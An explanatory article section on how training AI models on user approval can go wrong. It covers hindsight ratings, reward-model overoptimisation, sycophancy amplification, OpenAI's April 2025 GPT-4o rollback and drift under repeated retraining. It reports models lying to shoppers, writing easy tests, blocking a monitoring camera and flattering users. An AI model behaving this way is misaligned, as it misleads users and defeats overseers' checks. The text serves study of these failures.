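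METR did not trust these estimates much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk doing them unaided. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the real speed-up is likely larger. The follow-up is a good reason not to claim that AI slows programmers down today, but it gives no reason to think programmers have become better at estimating the effect.

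### Rating a purchase before and after it arrives

When the result is hidden at first, a rating given after it becomes visible should be better. The most direct test of this idea is *RLHS*, in which Liang and colleagues simulated a shop where the assistant knows more than the customers.

Let s be the true state of the world, such as which features each television has, and let z be the customer's state of mind after talking to the assistant. U(s, z) is how well things turn out, on average, for a customer in that state of mind. Liang and colleagues define

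foresight value = the average of U(s, z), with s drawn from what the customer believes, b(s | z)

hindsight value = the average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a separate model of the world, P(s)

In both cases, the assistant can affect the outcome by influencing what the customer does, which is the purpose of advice. But if the separate model never sees the conversation, false expectations can raise only the foresight value.

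Each of the shop's three products has a price and eight other features, and each simulated customer has a requirement such as 8K resolution. At the end, the customer buys one product or none, and the team scores the result:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- U = (lowest price of any product that meets it) / (price paid) if the product meets it

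A customer who pays $1,000 for an 8K television when another one costs $800 therefore scores 0.8.

In an invented case, none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest assistant says so, the customer leaves, and the score is 0. A dishonest assistant claims that the cheapest one has it. The customer is now 90% sure of getting exactly the right television, so the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but its real score is −1. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer if the customer rates the assistant at the end of the conversation, but lower if the customer waits until after delivery.

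Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer and compared pairs of conversations, supplying 10,000 training comparisons for each task. It made these comparisons either at the end of the conversations or after receiving information about the outcomes.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction with Llama 2 rose steadily during training while utility fell sharply until it was negative, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern when trained to recommend restaurants and university courses.

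Then 200 people used Llama 3 in ten shopping scenarios, half with one finished version and half with the other. They asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
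|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company would normally see only the first row, which doesn't show that one chatbot is far worse than the other. The differences in the other rows are too large to be chance among 200 people. Ten scenarios are a small sample of shopping situations, but Liang and colleagues report that the version trained with hindsight did consistently better across them.

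People who gave the version trained with hindsight a higher first rating also tended to get a better result, but the team found no significant link for the version trained on immediate feedback. This suggests that immediate ratings can be a reasonable guide when the assistant is honest, and that training on them can make them less informative.

The effects outside the shop were smaller. On TrustLLM, a general test of trustworthiness, Llama 3's average score for avoiding false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training. Training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43, but that drop is too small to show that learning to mislead shoppers makes a chatbot dishonest about everything.

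### The reliance on simulated outcomes

During training, a language model simulated both the customer and the world. People tested only the finished chatbots, and because they made no real purchases, they never experienced the consequences of a bad one.

Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, and Liang and colleagues argue that it can work even if the simulator makes mistakes. Suppose the simulator gets a television's resolution wrong one time in ten. If the simulator cannot see the conversation, lying does not make this error more likely, so the assistant has no incentive to lie.

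This is a good argument about deception, but the advice can still be wrong. If the simulator wrongly assumes that expensive televisions always last longer, hindsight feedback will teach the assistant to recommend expensive ones, even if the assistant describes every product truthfully.

Keeping the simulator independent is also easier in a shop than elsewhere, because product specifications exist separately from the conversation. If a user asks how to handle a quarrel with a friend, the simulator's only information about the friend is the user's account. Removing that account leaves the simulator with nothing to work with, but if the company keeps it, the simulated friend will behave as the user described, possibly after the assistant has spent several messages encouraging the user's view.

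### Ratings from people who seem to have acted on the advice

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it might be "disempowering" people, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a theory that the user's relatives are spying on them, declare the user's partner "toxic", or script a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

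A Claude model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had screened out those with little relevance. Its classifications were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential for severe distortion of beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

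The findings about approval come from a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions.

The team then searched for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user reporting that they had sent Claude's message and regretted it. Approval in these cases was well below average for value judgements and actions. It stayed above average for beliefs, even though these users had adopted a false belief and in some cases had apparently acted on it.

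The drop in approval for value judgements and actions is weaker evidence that waiting for the outcome helps than it seems. Claude often recognised these cases because the user expressed regret, such as "you made me do stupid things". Someone who writes this and then clicks thumbs down has expressed the same dissatisfaction twice. A user who followed equally bad advice but never noticed the harm would probably not be in the group.

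There may also have been few such cases. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs of distorted actions, and none showed signs of distorted value judgements. The evidence of lower approval for distorted value judgements therefore comes entirely from the rated collection.

The result for beliefs shows a clearer limit of later ratings, because people judge an outcome using beliefs that the conversation may have changed. A user who now thinks their relatives are spying on them may take an awkward family dinner as confirmation and feel grateful for the assistant's warning. Waiting to collect a rating works for a television partly because the buyer can soon check its resolution.

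None of this shows that distortion causes approval. Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and that the collection probably contains too many very good and very bad conversations. Sharma and colleagues also could not see how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who want a verdict on their relationship may be generous raters. The higher approval appears across subject areas, so topic alone doesn't explain it.

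If users approve of these conversations, a reward model might learn to favour them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw a disempowering answer from an assistant, for example by ending with a request for a moral verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each. The preference model then picked the best answer from increasingly large sets of these, since a larger set gives its preferences more influence.

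The share of disempowering answers did not change substantially. The preference model did not strongly share the bias in the thumbs ratings, but it didn't counteract it either. The test could have missed a small effect, because the model that classified the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed the same. Choosing among 32 answers also optimises for the score much less strongly than training an assistant to maximise it.

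### When rewarding outcomes backfires

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue against rewarding an assistant for results whenever someone can measure them, even if hindsight is more accurate. They worry about assistants that take several steps, because an early step can make a later reward easier to get without making the result any better.

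In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were easy to pass. In another experiment, an agent had to push boxes around a grid while monitored by a camera, and it learned to block the camera so that it could collect more reward than it should have.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this worthwhile because it credits each step with the rewards that follow. If rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, the credit for step t is

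rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA cuts off everything after the first term and adds an overseer's judgement, Aₜ, of how useful the step seems for the future:

rₜ + Aₜ

In MONA, the overseer rates each step by its expected consequences, but training does not pass later rewards back to earlier steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and weak tests every time. Rewarding the outcome gives the model an average of 0.6 for writing thorough tests and 1 for writing weak ones. An overseer who reads the tests might give the thorough ones 0.8 and the weak ones 0.2. Under MONA, the model then learns to write thorough tests, because the reward for passing them doesn't count toward the step in which it wrote them.

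This need not contradict *RLHS*, where approval before the outcome was the problem, because the person who approves is different. In the shop, the approver is a customer who cannot see the specifications and must take the assistant's word for them. MONA needs an overseer who can inspect a step and understand where it leads. If that overseer were the customer, the lie about the television would still earn approval, because deceiving someone takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their method prevents this.

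The assistant in the shop also couldn't tamper with the outcome, because nothing it said could change a television's resolution. If a company instead rewarded a real shopping assistant for every product that customers kept, and the same assistant handled returns, the assistant could raise its score by making returns difficult. Hindsight feedback would then reward the kind of gaming that MONA prevents.

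Rating after the outcome is therefore better when the rater lacks information at first and the assistant cannot influence how the company later measures the result. Approval in advance suits tasks in which the assistant takes many steps and could interfere with that measurement, provided a competent reviewer checks the steps. However, an assistant trained this way will avoid a good step if its reviewer does not see why it is useful.

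Many coding tasks need both a reviewer's judgment and a measured outcome. A reviewer can reject a weak test on reading it but may miss a flaw that appears only under heavy use. The company could have reviewers judge the agent's steps as it works, and separately measure the finished program with tests that the agent can neither see nor edit. It would have to be careful how it uses the test scores, because if reviewers learn to approve whatever has scored well in the past, their approval will again reward the agent for gaming those scores.

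### What waiting costs

Cursor's coding agent gets a new version every five hours, so a rating that arrives after two weeks would describe a model 67 versions out of date. Training on slower feedback also leaves any harmful behaviour in place until the first results come in.

Many late ratings never arrive. Ibrahim and colleagues paid their participants and offered a $10 bonus for finishing, yet 15.7% of those with a chatbot did not complete all twelve sessions in three weeks. In a control group that only had to fill in surveys at the start and end, 10% did not complete both. Users of an ordinary product, who aren't paid, would presumably drop out much more often.

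The users who don't return may also be the ones whose ratings matter most. As Sharma and colleagues point out, someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Satisfied users are more likely to still be around when the company asks, so selection bias can inflate late ratings.

Hindsight ratings are especially hard to use for catching bad advice against doing something. If the assistant wrongly says that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, the customer leaves without a purchase that could reveal the mistake. In the study by Liang and colleagues, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, while people who bought nothing received no new information. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings could therefore avoid complaints by talking people out of purchases, job applications or medical appointments that would have helped them.

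A company needs far fewer late ratings to compare two finished assistants than to train one. If it followed up with 20 buyers from each of the two shopping chatbots, it would expect about 13 regretful customers from one and 5 from the other. That gap is nearly three times the standard error, so even this small survey would probably reveal a difference that the end-of-conversation ratings did not show.

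## What happens when the assistant is trained hard on approval

In experiments on personal advice, people rated an agreeing chatbot about 9% higher than a disagreeing one. Training can turn a small preference like this into a large change in behaviour, because each update moves the model a little further towards whatever scores higher. The size of the change depends on how hard the company optimises for ratings and on any constraints that keep the model near its starting point.

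### Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces Goodhart's law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Approval may be a fair guide to quality while nobody is trying to raise it, but an assistant trained on approval also learns ways to win it that have nothing to do with quality.

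Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The suggestions with the highest ratings include good ones and lucky ones, and choosing by rating selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On average,

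quality above average = (score above average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely something varies. If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real. The company gets less than it hoped for, but quality still rises whenever the score does, so this kind of noise can't make heavy training harmful.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches situations where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons people made, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, without limit. The assistant then writes answers longer than any that people judged, and the extra length stops helping.

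In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. For example, human advisers who know a subject well often sound sure, so confidence can be a sign of knowledge, but training an assistant to sound sure does not give it that knowledge.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with different goals that works against the measure. Ordinary training is enough to explain Composer's broken tool calls, so they are not necessarily an example.

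### The penalty for moving away

Developers use the KL penalty introduced earlier to keep a trained model near its starting point. For each answer from the trained model, they divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm. KL is the average of this number over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing. If the starting model chose evenly between two answers and the trained model always gives the same one, KL is log 2, or about 0.69.

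The earlier invented example shows how much the penalty can do. Users approve 50% of careful suggestions and 65% of confident ones, although the careful ones help 60% of the time and the confident ones only 45%. The assistant starts with half of each. Let c be the share of confident suggestions after training and b the strength of the penalty, which the earlier formula called β. If the reward is approval, training maximises

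0.50 + 0.15c − b × KL

By the exact solution given earlier, the optimum multiplies the old probability of each suggestion by e^(reward/b). The two rewards differ by 0.15 and the assistant starts with half of each kind, so

c/(1 − c) = exp(0.15/b)

The penalised optimum therefore multiplies the odds of a confident suggestion by exp(0.15/b).

| Penalty strength b | Confident suggestions | Approved | Truly helped | KL |
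|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 52% | 57.9% | 52.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.15 | 73% | 61% | 49% | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 64% | 46% | 0.50 |
| No penalty | 100% | 65% | 45% | 0.69 |

A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but the assistant still moves in the wrong direction, because the penalty reflects only which suggestions the assistant used to make, not which ones help.

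True help falls from the first step in this example because the assistant can change only how often it is confident. A real assistant also makes mistakes that users recognise. Suppose that a third of its suggestions are broken, that users approve 10% of these and 10% of these help, and that the rest are half careful and half confident. As the penalty weakens, training at first does more good by removing broken suggestions than harm by favouring confident ones, so true help rises from 38% to about 48% near b = 0.15. By b = 0.05 almost no broken suggestions are left, and true help has fallen to 46%, while approval has risen throughout.

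The KL penalty is also weaker than it looks if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose that one answer in a million gets a score 1,000 points too high. A model that learns to give such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, while its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08.

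*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that KL penalties can fail in this way. Its method uses the probability that people would prefer an answer to a reference answer as the reward, so the reward cannot exceed 1. A predicted chance of approval has the same limit, but that would not have helped in the table above, where an error of a few percentage points was enough to cause the problem.

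### Where further training starts to hurt

Nobody can plot the rise and fall of true quality for a real product, because nobody observes true quality for most suggestions. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI created a setting where they could plot something similar. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of human raters. The team used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the assistant's answers.

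They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the assistant as it is, has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the small model. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself. Under both methods the gold score first rose and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

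best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The team fitted α and β to the data. In both formulas, α describes the initial improvement and β, which is unrelated to the penalty β, describes how quickly it wears off. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak with about 1,400 answers to choose from.

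Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They are more cautious about the other formula very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the assistant could train against them for longer before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger assistant started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

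The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, choosing the strength of the penalty means guessing where the gold score peaks.

Quality also peaks and then falls when a model is trained directly on preferences, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

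In these curves, the gold model represents the people who rate, so a falling gold score corresponds to falling approval from real users, which a company can measure. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels people give can also differ from what they want, a gap their experiment could not include. When Meta trained its chatbot on heart reactions, real users gave it 28% more hearts. By that measure the training was still succeeding, although the chatbot's helpfulness score had already fallen.

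### More ratings, more rounds and more judges

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe amount of training depends on the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a company has M comparisons and allows a KL of at most K, the expected gain in true reward cannot exceed roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

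Here σ is how much the true reward varies between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. The reasoning is that M comparisons can identify at most the best of about M answers. If rewards follow a bell curve, the reward of the best one grows only with the square root of log M.

The bound suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). If the company sets a smaller budget, it leaves some of the information in its ratings unused. Exceeding log(pM) brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of ratings raises log(pM) by 0.69, so it justifies only a slightly larger budget.

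In the test of this rule, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The best gain each reward model could achieve closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model when the labels were noisy. The data therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact formula. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

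Aouad and colleagues tested their rule by choosing and reweighting stored answers, without training an assistant. In the noisy runs about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's choice, but these errors were random and became rarer as the difference between two answers grew. However, more ratings would not average out users' bias towards confident suggestions, so log(pM) would measure only how far the company could go in satisfying that bias.

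Another remedy is to stop, collect fresh ratings of the new assistant's answers, retrain the reward model and resume training. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. Returns diminish quickly under this formula, since going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up.

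Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with a small assistant and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point if every round restarted from the original assistant. The gains slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method they tried. Pooling the ratings from all rounds worked best.

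Results depended heavily on where each round started. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's assistant, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending the parameters from before and after each round worked better but did not fix the worst runs. A better reward model therefore does not automatically undo what an assistant learned from a worse one.

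This is relevant to a product like Composer because Cursor updates it from users' reactions to the current checkpoint, so each update probably starts from the latest model. However, Cursor tests each checkpoint before releasing it, while every round in the simulation ran for 6,000 steps regardless of the damage. The simulation also restarted the successful runs from the original assistant, so it doesn't directly test the prediction by Gao and colleagues, in which the distances add up.

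A company can also average the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if averaging brings the score closer to the true reward on the starting model's answers, more of the gain from training carries over to the true reward.

How much closer it gets depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that J reward models each have an error of variance v, and that the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard result:

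variance of the average error = v × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6v, and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505v, which is slightly less of a reduction than two independent models would give. Reward models trained on the same users' ratings are likely to share those users' errors.

Disagreement between the models does not help detect such errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates confident suggestions by the same amount, the scores are the same as if confident suggestions really were that much better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as audited outcomes, or further assumptions.

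*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an example of this failure in training. A model learned to solve school mathematics problems with other models' judgements as its reward, instead of the correct answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one. But after an initial improvement, the share of correct solutions fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with one evaluator. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

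### How training amplifies agreement

If users prefer agreement, an error in its favour is exactly the kind that reward models would share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases an assistant's agreement with false beliefs. Take a request in which the user states something false. Let p be the chance that the starting model agrees, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r/b) over its agreeing and its correcting answers, where r is the reward. Under the penalised optimum,

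rise in the chance of agreeing = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/b) over all answers. The earlier example is a special case, with confident suggestions in place of agreeing ones. At b = 0.15 the formula gives a rise of 23 percentage points, from 50% to 73%.

The factor p × (1 − p) means that training amplifies a tendency the assistant already has. If the starting model never agrees with a certain falsehood, p is zero and no preference for agreement can increase it. The effect is largest when the starting model agrees with the falsehood half the time.

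With a strong penalty, training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, and reduces it if they score lower. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if the average is lower. Suppose that every correction scores 1, and that agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 5, perhaps because it is especially charming. Starting from an even split, training with b = 1 reduces agreement slightly, to 48%, while training with b = 0.5 increases it to 97%. A company that tried light training first, with b = 1, would conclude that its reward discouraged sycophancy.

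Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to people's choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the reward model fits those choices perfectly, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the log-odds of choosing them, averaged over such pairs, are positive. People who hold opposite views may each prefer to hear that they are right, so collecting ratings from both camps can still train the reward model to score agreement higher.

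They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the request rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to mark down the correction. After-the-fact ratings nearly always come from the person who made the request, so if the conjecture is right, an assistant that learns from its users is more prone to this bias than one that learns from independent annotators.

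To see how common the bias is, the team took factual questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

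Optimisation should make the assistant more truthful on the remaining 60% to 70% of questions, so overall sycophancy could rise or fall depending on what users ask. But the generated answers came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, and the reward models were not trained on thumbs ratings from a product, so the percentages may be quite different for an assistant's own users.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops the rise in sycophancy. It subtracts b × log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, whenever that number is positive. In the confident-suggestion example, the penalty is 0.15, equal to the difference in approval, and the share of confident suggestions stays at 50%. The assistant would then be as sycophantic as it was before training.

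They have not trained an assistant with this correction, although earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-n sampling. The difficulty is recognising agreement with a false belief, because users often imply their beliefs without stating them. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector can learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

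OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a company adding users' ratings to the reward and getting a more sycophantic assistant. The rollout to ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided this was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

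OpenAI's short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller post on 2 May described several changes in the update, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the assistant's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually, but the company believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

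A weaker primary signal could have this effect even if the thumbs signal was small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward is 0.3 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.2 higher for the flattering one. The total reward is then 0.1 higher for the honest answer. If other changes halve the influence of the primary reward, the total becomes 0.05 higher for the flattering answer. With b = 0.02, that difference would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by about 12.

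Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI launched the model based on those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

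The trial could not have provided an independent check. OpenAI says that such trials look at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups should do well on the ratings, and people's preference for agreement could easily help it on the other two measures. The testers were the only part of the process that depended on neither a prepared test nor users' approval.

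OpenAI would know what it shipped, what its tests found and why it went ahead, so its account of those facts is good evidence. It was much less certain about what caused the sycophancy. It called its explanation an "early assessment", said each change "may have played a part", and described the thumbs ratings as "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

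Several changes shipped together, so the two posts don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without that signal and compare the two models, and neither post reports such a comparison. It is also unclear how new the signal was. The second post says the update introduced an additional reward from thumbs ratings, while the first describes thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI teaches its models in general. The theory makes it plausible that the ratings contributed, but it is also consistent with the weakened primary reward causing most of the sycophancy.

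OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and give users more control over the assistant's personality.

In its first post, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy, but did not explain how. It also planned to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change would help more with advice people come to regret than with false beliefs they continue to hold. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

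## Repeated retraining on the assistant's own rated output

OpenAI noticed within days that its update was sycophantic and could restore the previous version. Drift that builds up over many releases is harder to notice. If a company trains each version on what users approved from the last, a small error in the ratings enters the training data again every round, yet no release looks much worse than the one before.

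### How a small bias compounds

In the running example, users approve 65% of confident suggestions and 50% of careful ones, although the careful ones help more often. Suppose the company trains each new version to imitate only the approved suggestions. Out of 100 suggestions of each kind, 65 confident ones and 50 careful ones stay in the data, so the ratio of confident to careful suggestions grows by a factor of 65/50, or 1.3, every round. Starting from an even mix, the ratio reaches 1.3¹⁰, or about 14 to 1, after ten rounds.

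| Rounds of retraining | Confident suggestions | Approved | Truly helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 57% | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| 5 | 79% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| 10 | 93% | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 64.9% | 45.1% |

True help never falls by more than about one percentage point in a round, which is too little for an audit of 100 suggestions to detect reliably. A company that compared each version only with the previous one would probably miss the decline, and approval would rise every round.

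A KL penalty on distance from the previous version might not help either. The KL between successive versions stays below 0.01, so the penalty would have little effect. KL from the original assistant still reaches 0.45 after ten rounds. Training once with approval as the reward and a penalty strength of 0.057 would have produced the same assistant, so the small changes from ten rounds of imitation can have the same combined effect as one round of strong optimisation.

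Much smaller biases can also grow if releases are frequent. If users approved 51% of confident suggestions and 50% of careful ones, the ratio of confident to careful suggestions would grow by 2% a round, and confident suggestions would take 111 rounds to go from 50% to 90% of the total. At one release every five hours, the pace Cursor reported for Composer, that would take 23 days. Composer learns from rewards and penalties instead of pure imitation, so its drift would follow a different formula.

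Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one, and the chance of picking output x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much users like it. The next model imitates the picks. Something similar already happens with pictures: the image generator Midjourney offers four for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains the ones that users chose to enlarge. Each round raises the average of e^r by at least

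((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / (the highest value of e^r)

The variance is positive as long as users like some outputs better than others, so the average keeps rising until only the best-liked outputs are left. In the running example, average approval rises each round by exactly the variance in approval rate across suggestions divided by the average approval rate. In the first round, that is 0.0056/0.575, or about one percentage point.

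Ferbach and colleagues also tried the loop on a model that generates small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser picked 2,500 for the next round of training. When the chooser favoured aeroplanes, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

In another run, the chooser favoured any image that a classifier could label confidently, whatever it showed. Classifiers are more confident about some objects than others, so the proportions of the ten kinds became more and more unequal, although nobody had expressed a preference between them. Users who reward clear answers could push a coding assistant towards the solutions that are easiest to explain.

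### What fresh data can and cannot do

Now suppose that 20% of each round's training data is fresh, meaning that it comes from outside the loop, for instance from paid writers, and is half careful and half confident. The other 80% consists of approved suggestions from the last version. If a share c of the assistant's suggestions is confident now, the share in the next version is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.3c / (1 + 0.3c)

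The share of confident suggestions reaches 70% after ten rounds and settles near 71%, where the fresh data lower it as much as the ratings raise it. If 95% of the assistant's suggestions were confident at the start, the share would fall to the same level.

| Fresh data in each round | Confident suggestions settle at | Truly helped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 5% | 90% | 46.5% |
| 10% | 82% | 47.7% |
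| 20% | 71% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 56% | 51.6% |

Fresh data split evenly between careful and confident suggestions limit the drift, but the assistant still ends up more confident than it started. The content of the fresh data matters as much as the amount. If a fifth of the training data were fresh and 76% of that fifth were careful suggestions, the assistant would stay at an even mix. If all of that fifth were careful, confident suggestions would eventually drop to 13% of the assistant's output.

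Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar limit for their setup, assuming the reference data match what the first model produced. Let K be the number of outputs each pick is chosen from, and λ the number of picked outputs per reference example. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), KL from the starting point never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With K = 2 and one pick for every two reference examples, the limit is 0.69. With K = 4, the guarantee requires picks to make up less than a quarter of the training data. Even when the guarantee holds, the average of e^r ends up higher than it began, so the users' bias still has some effect.

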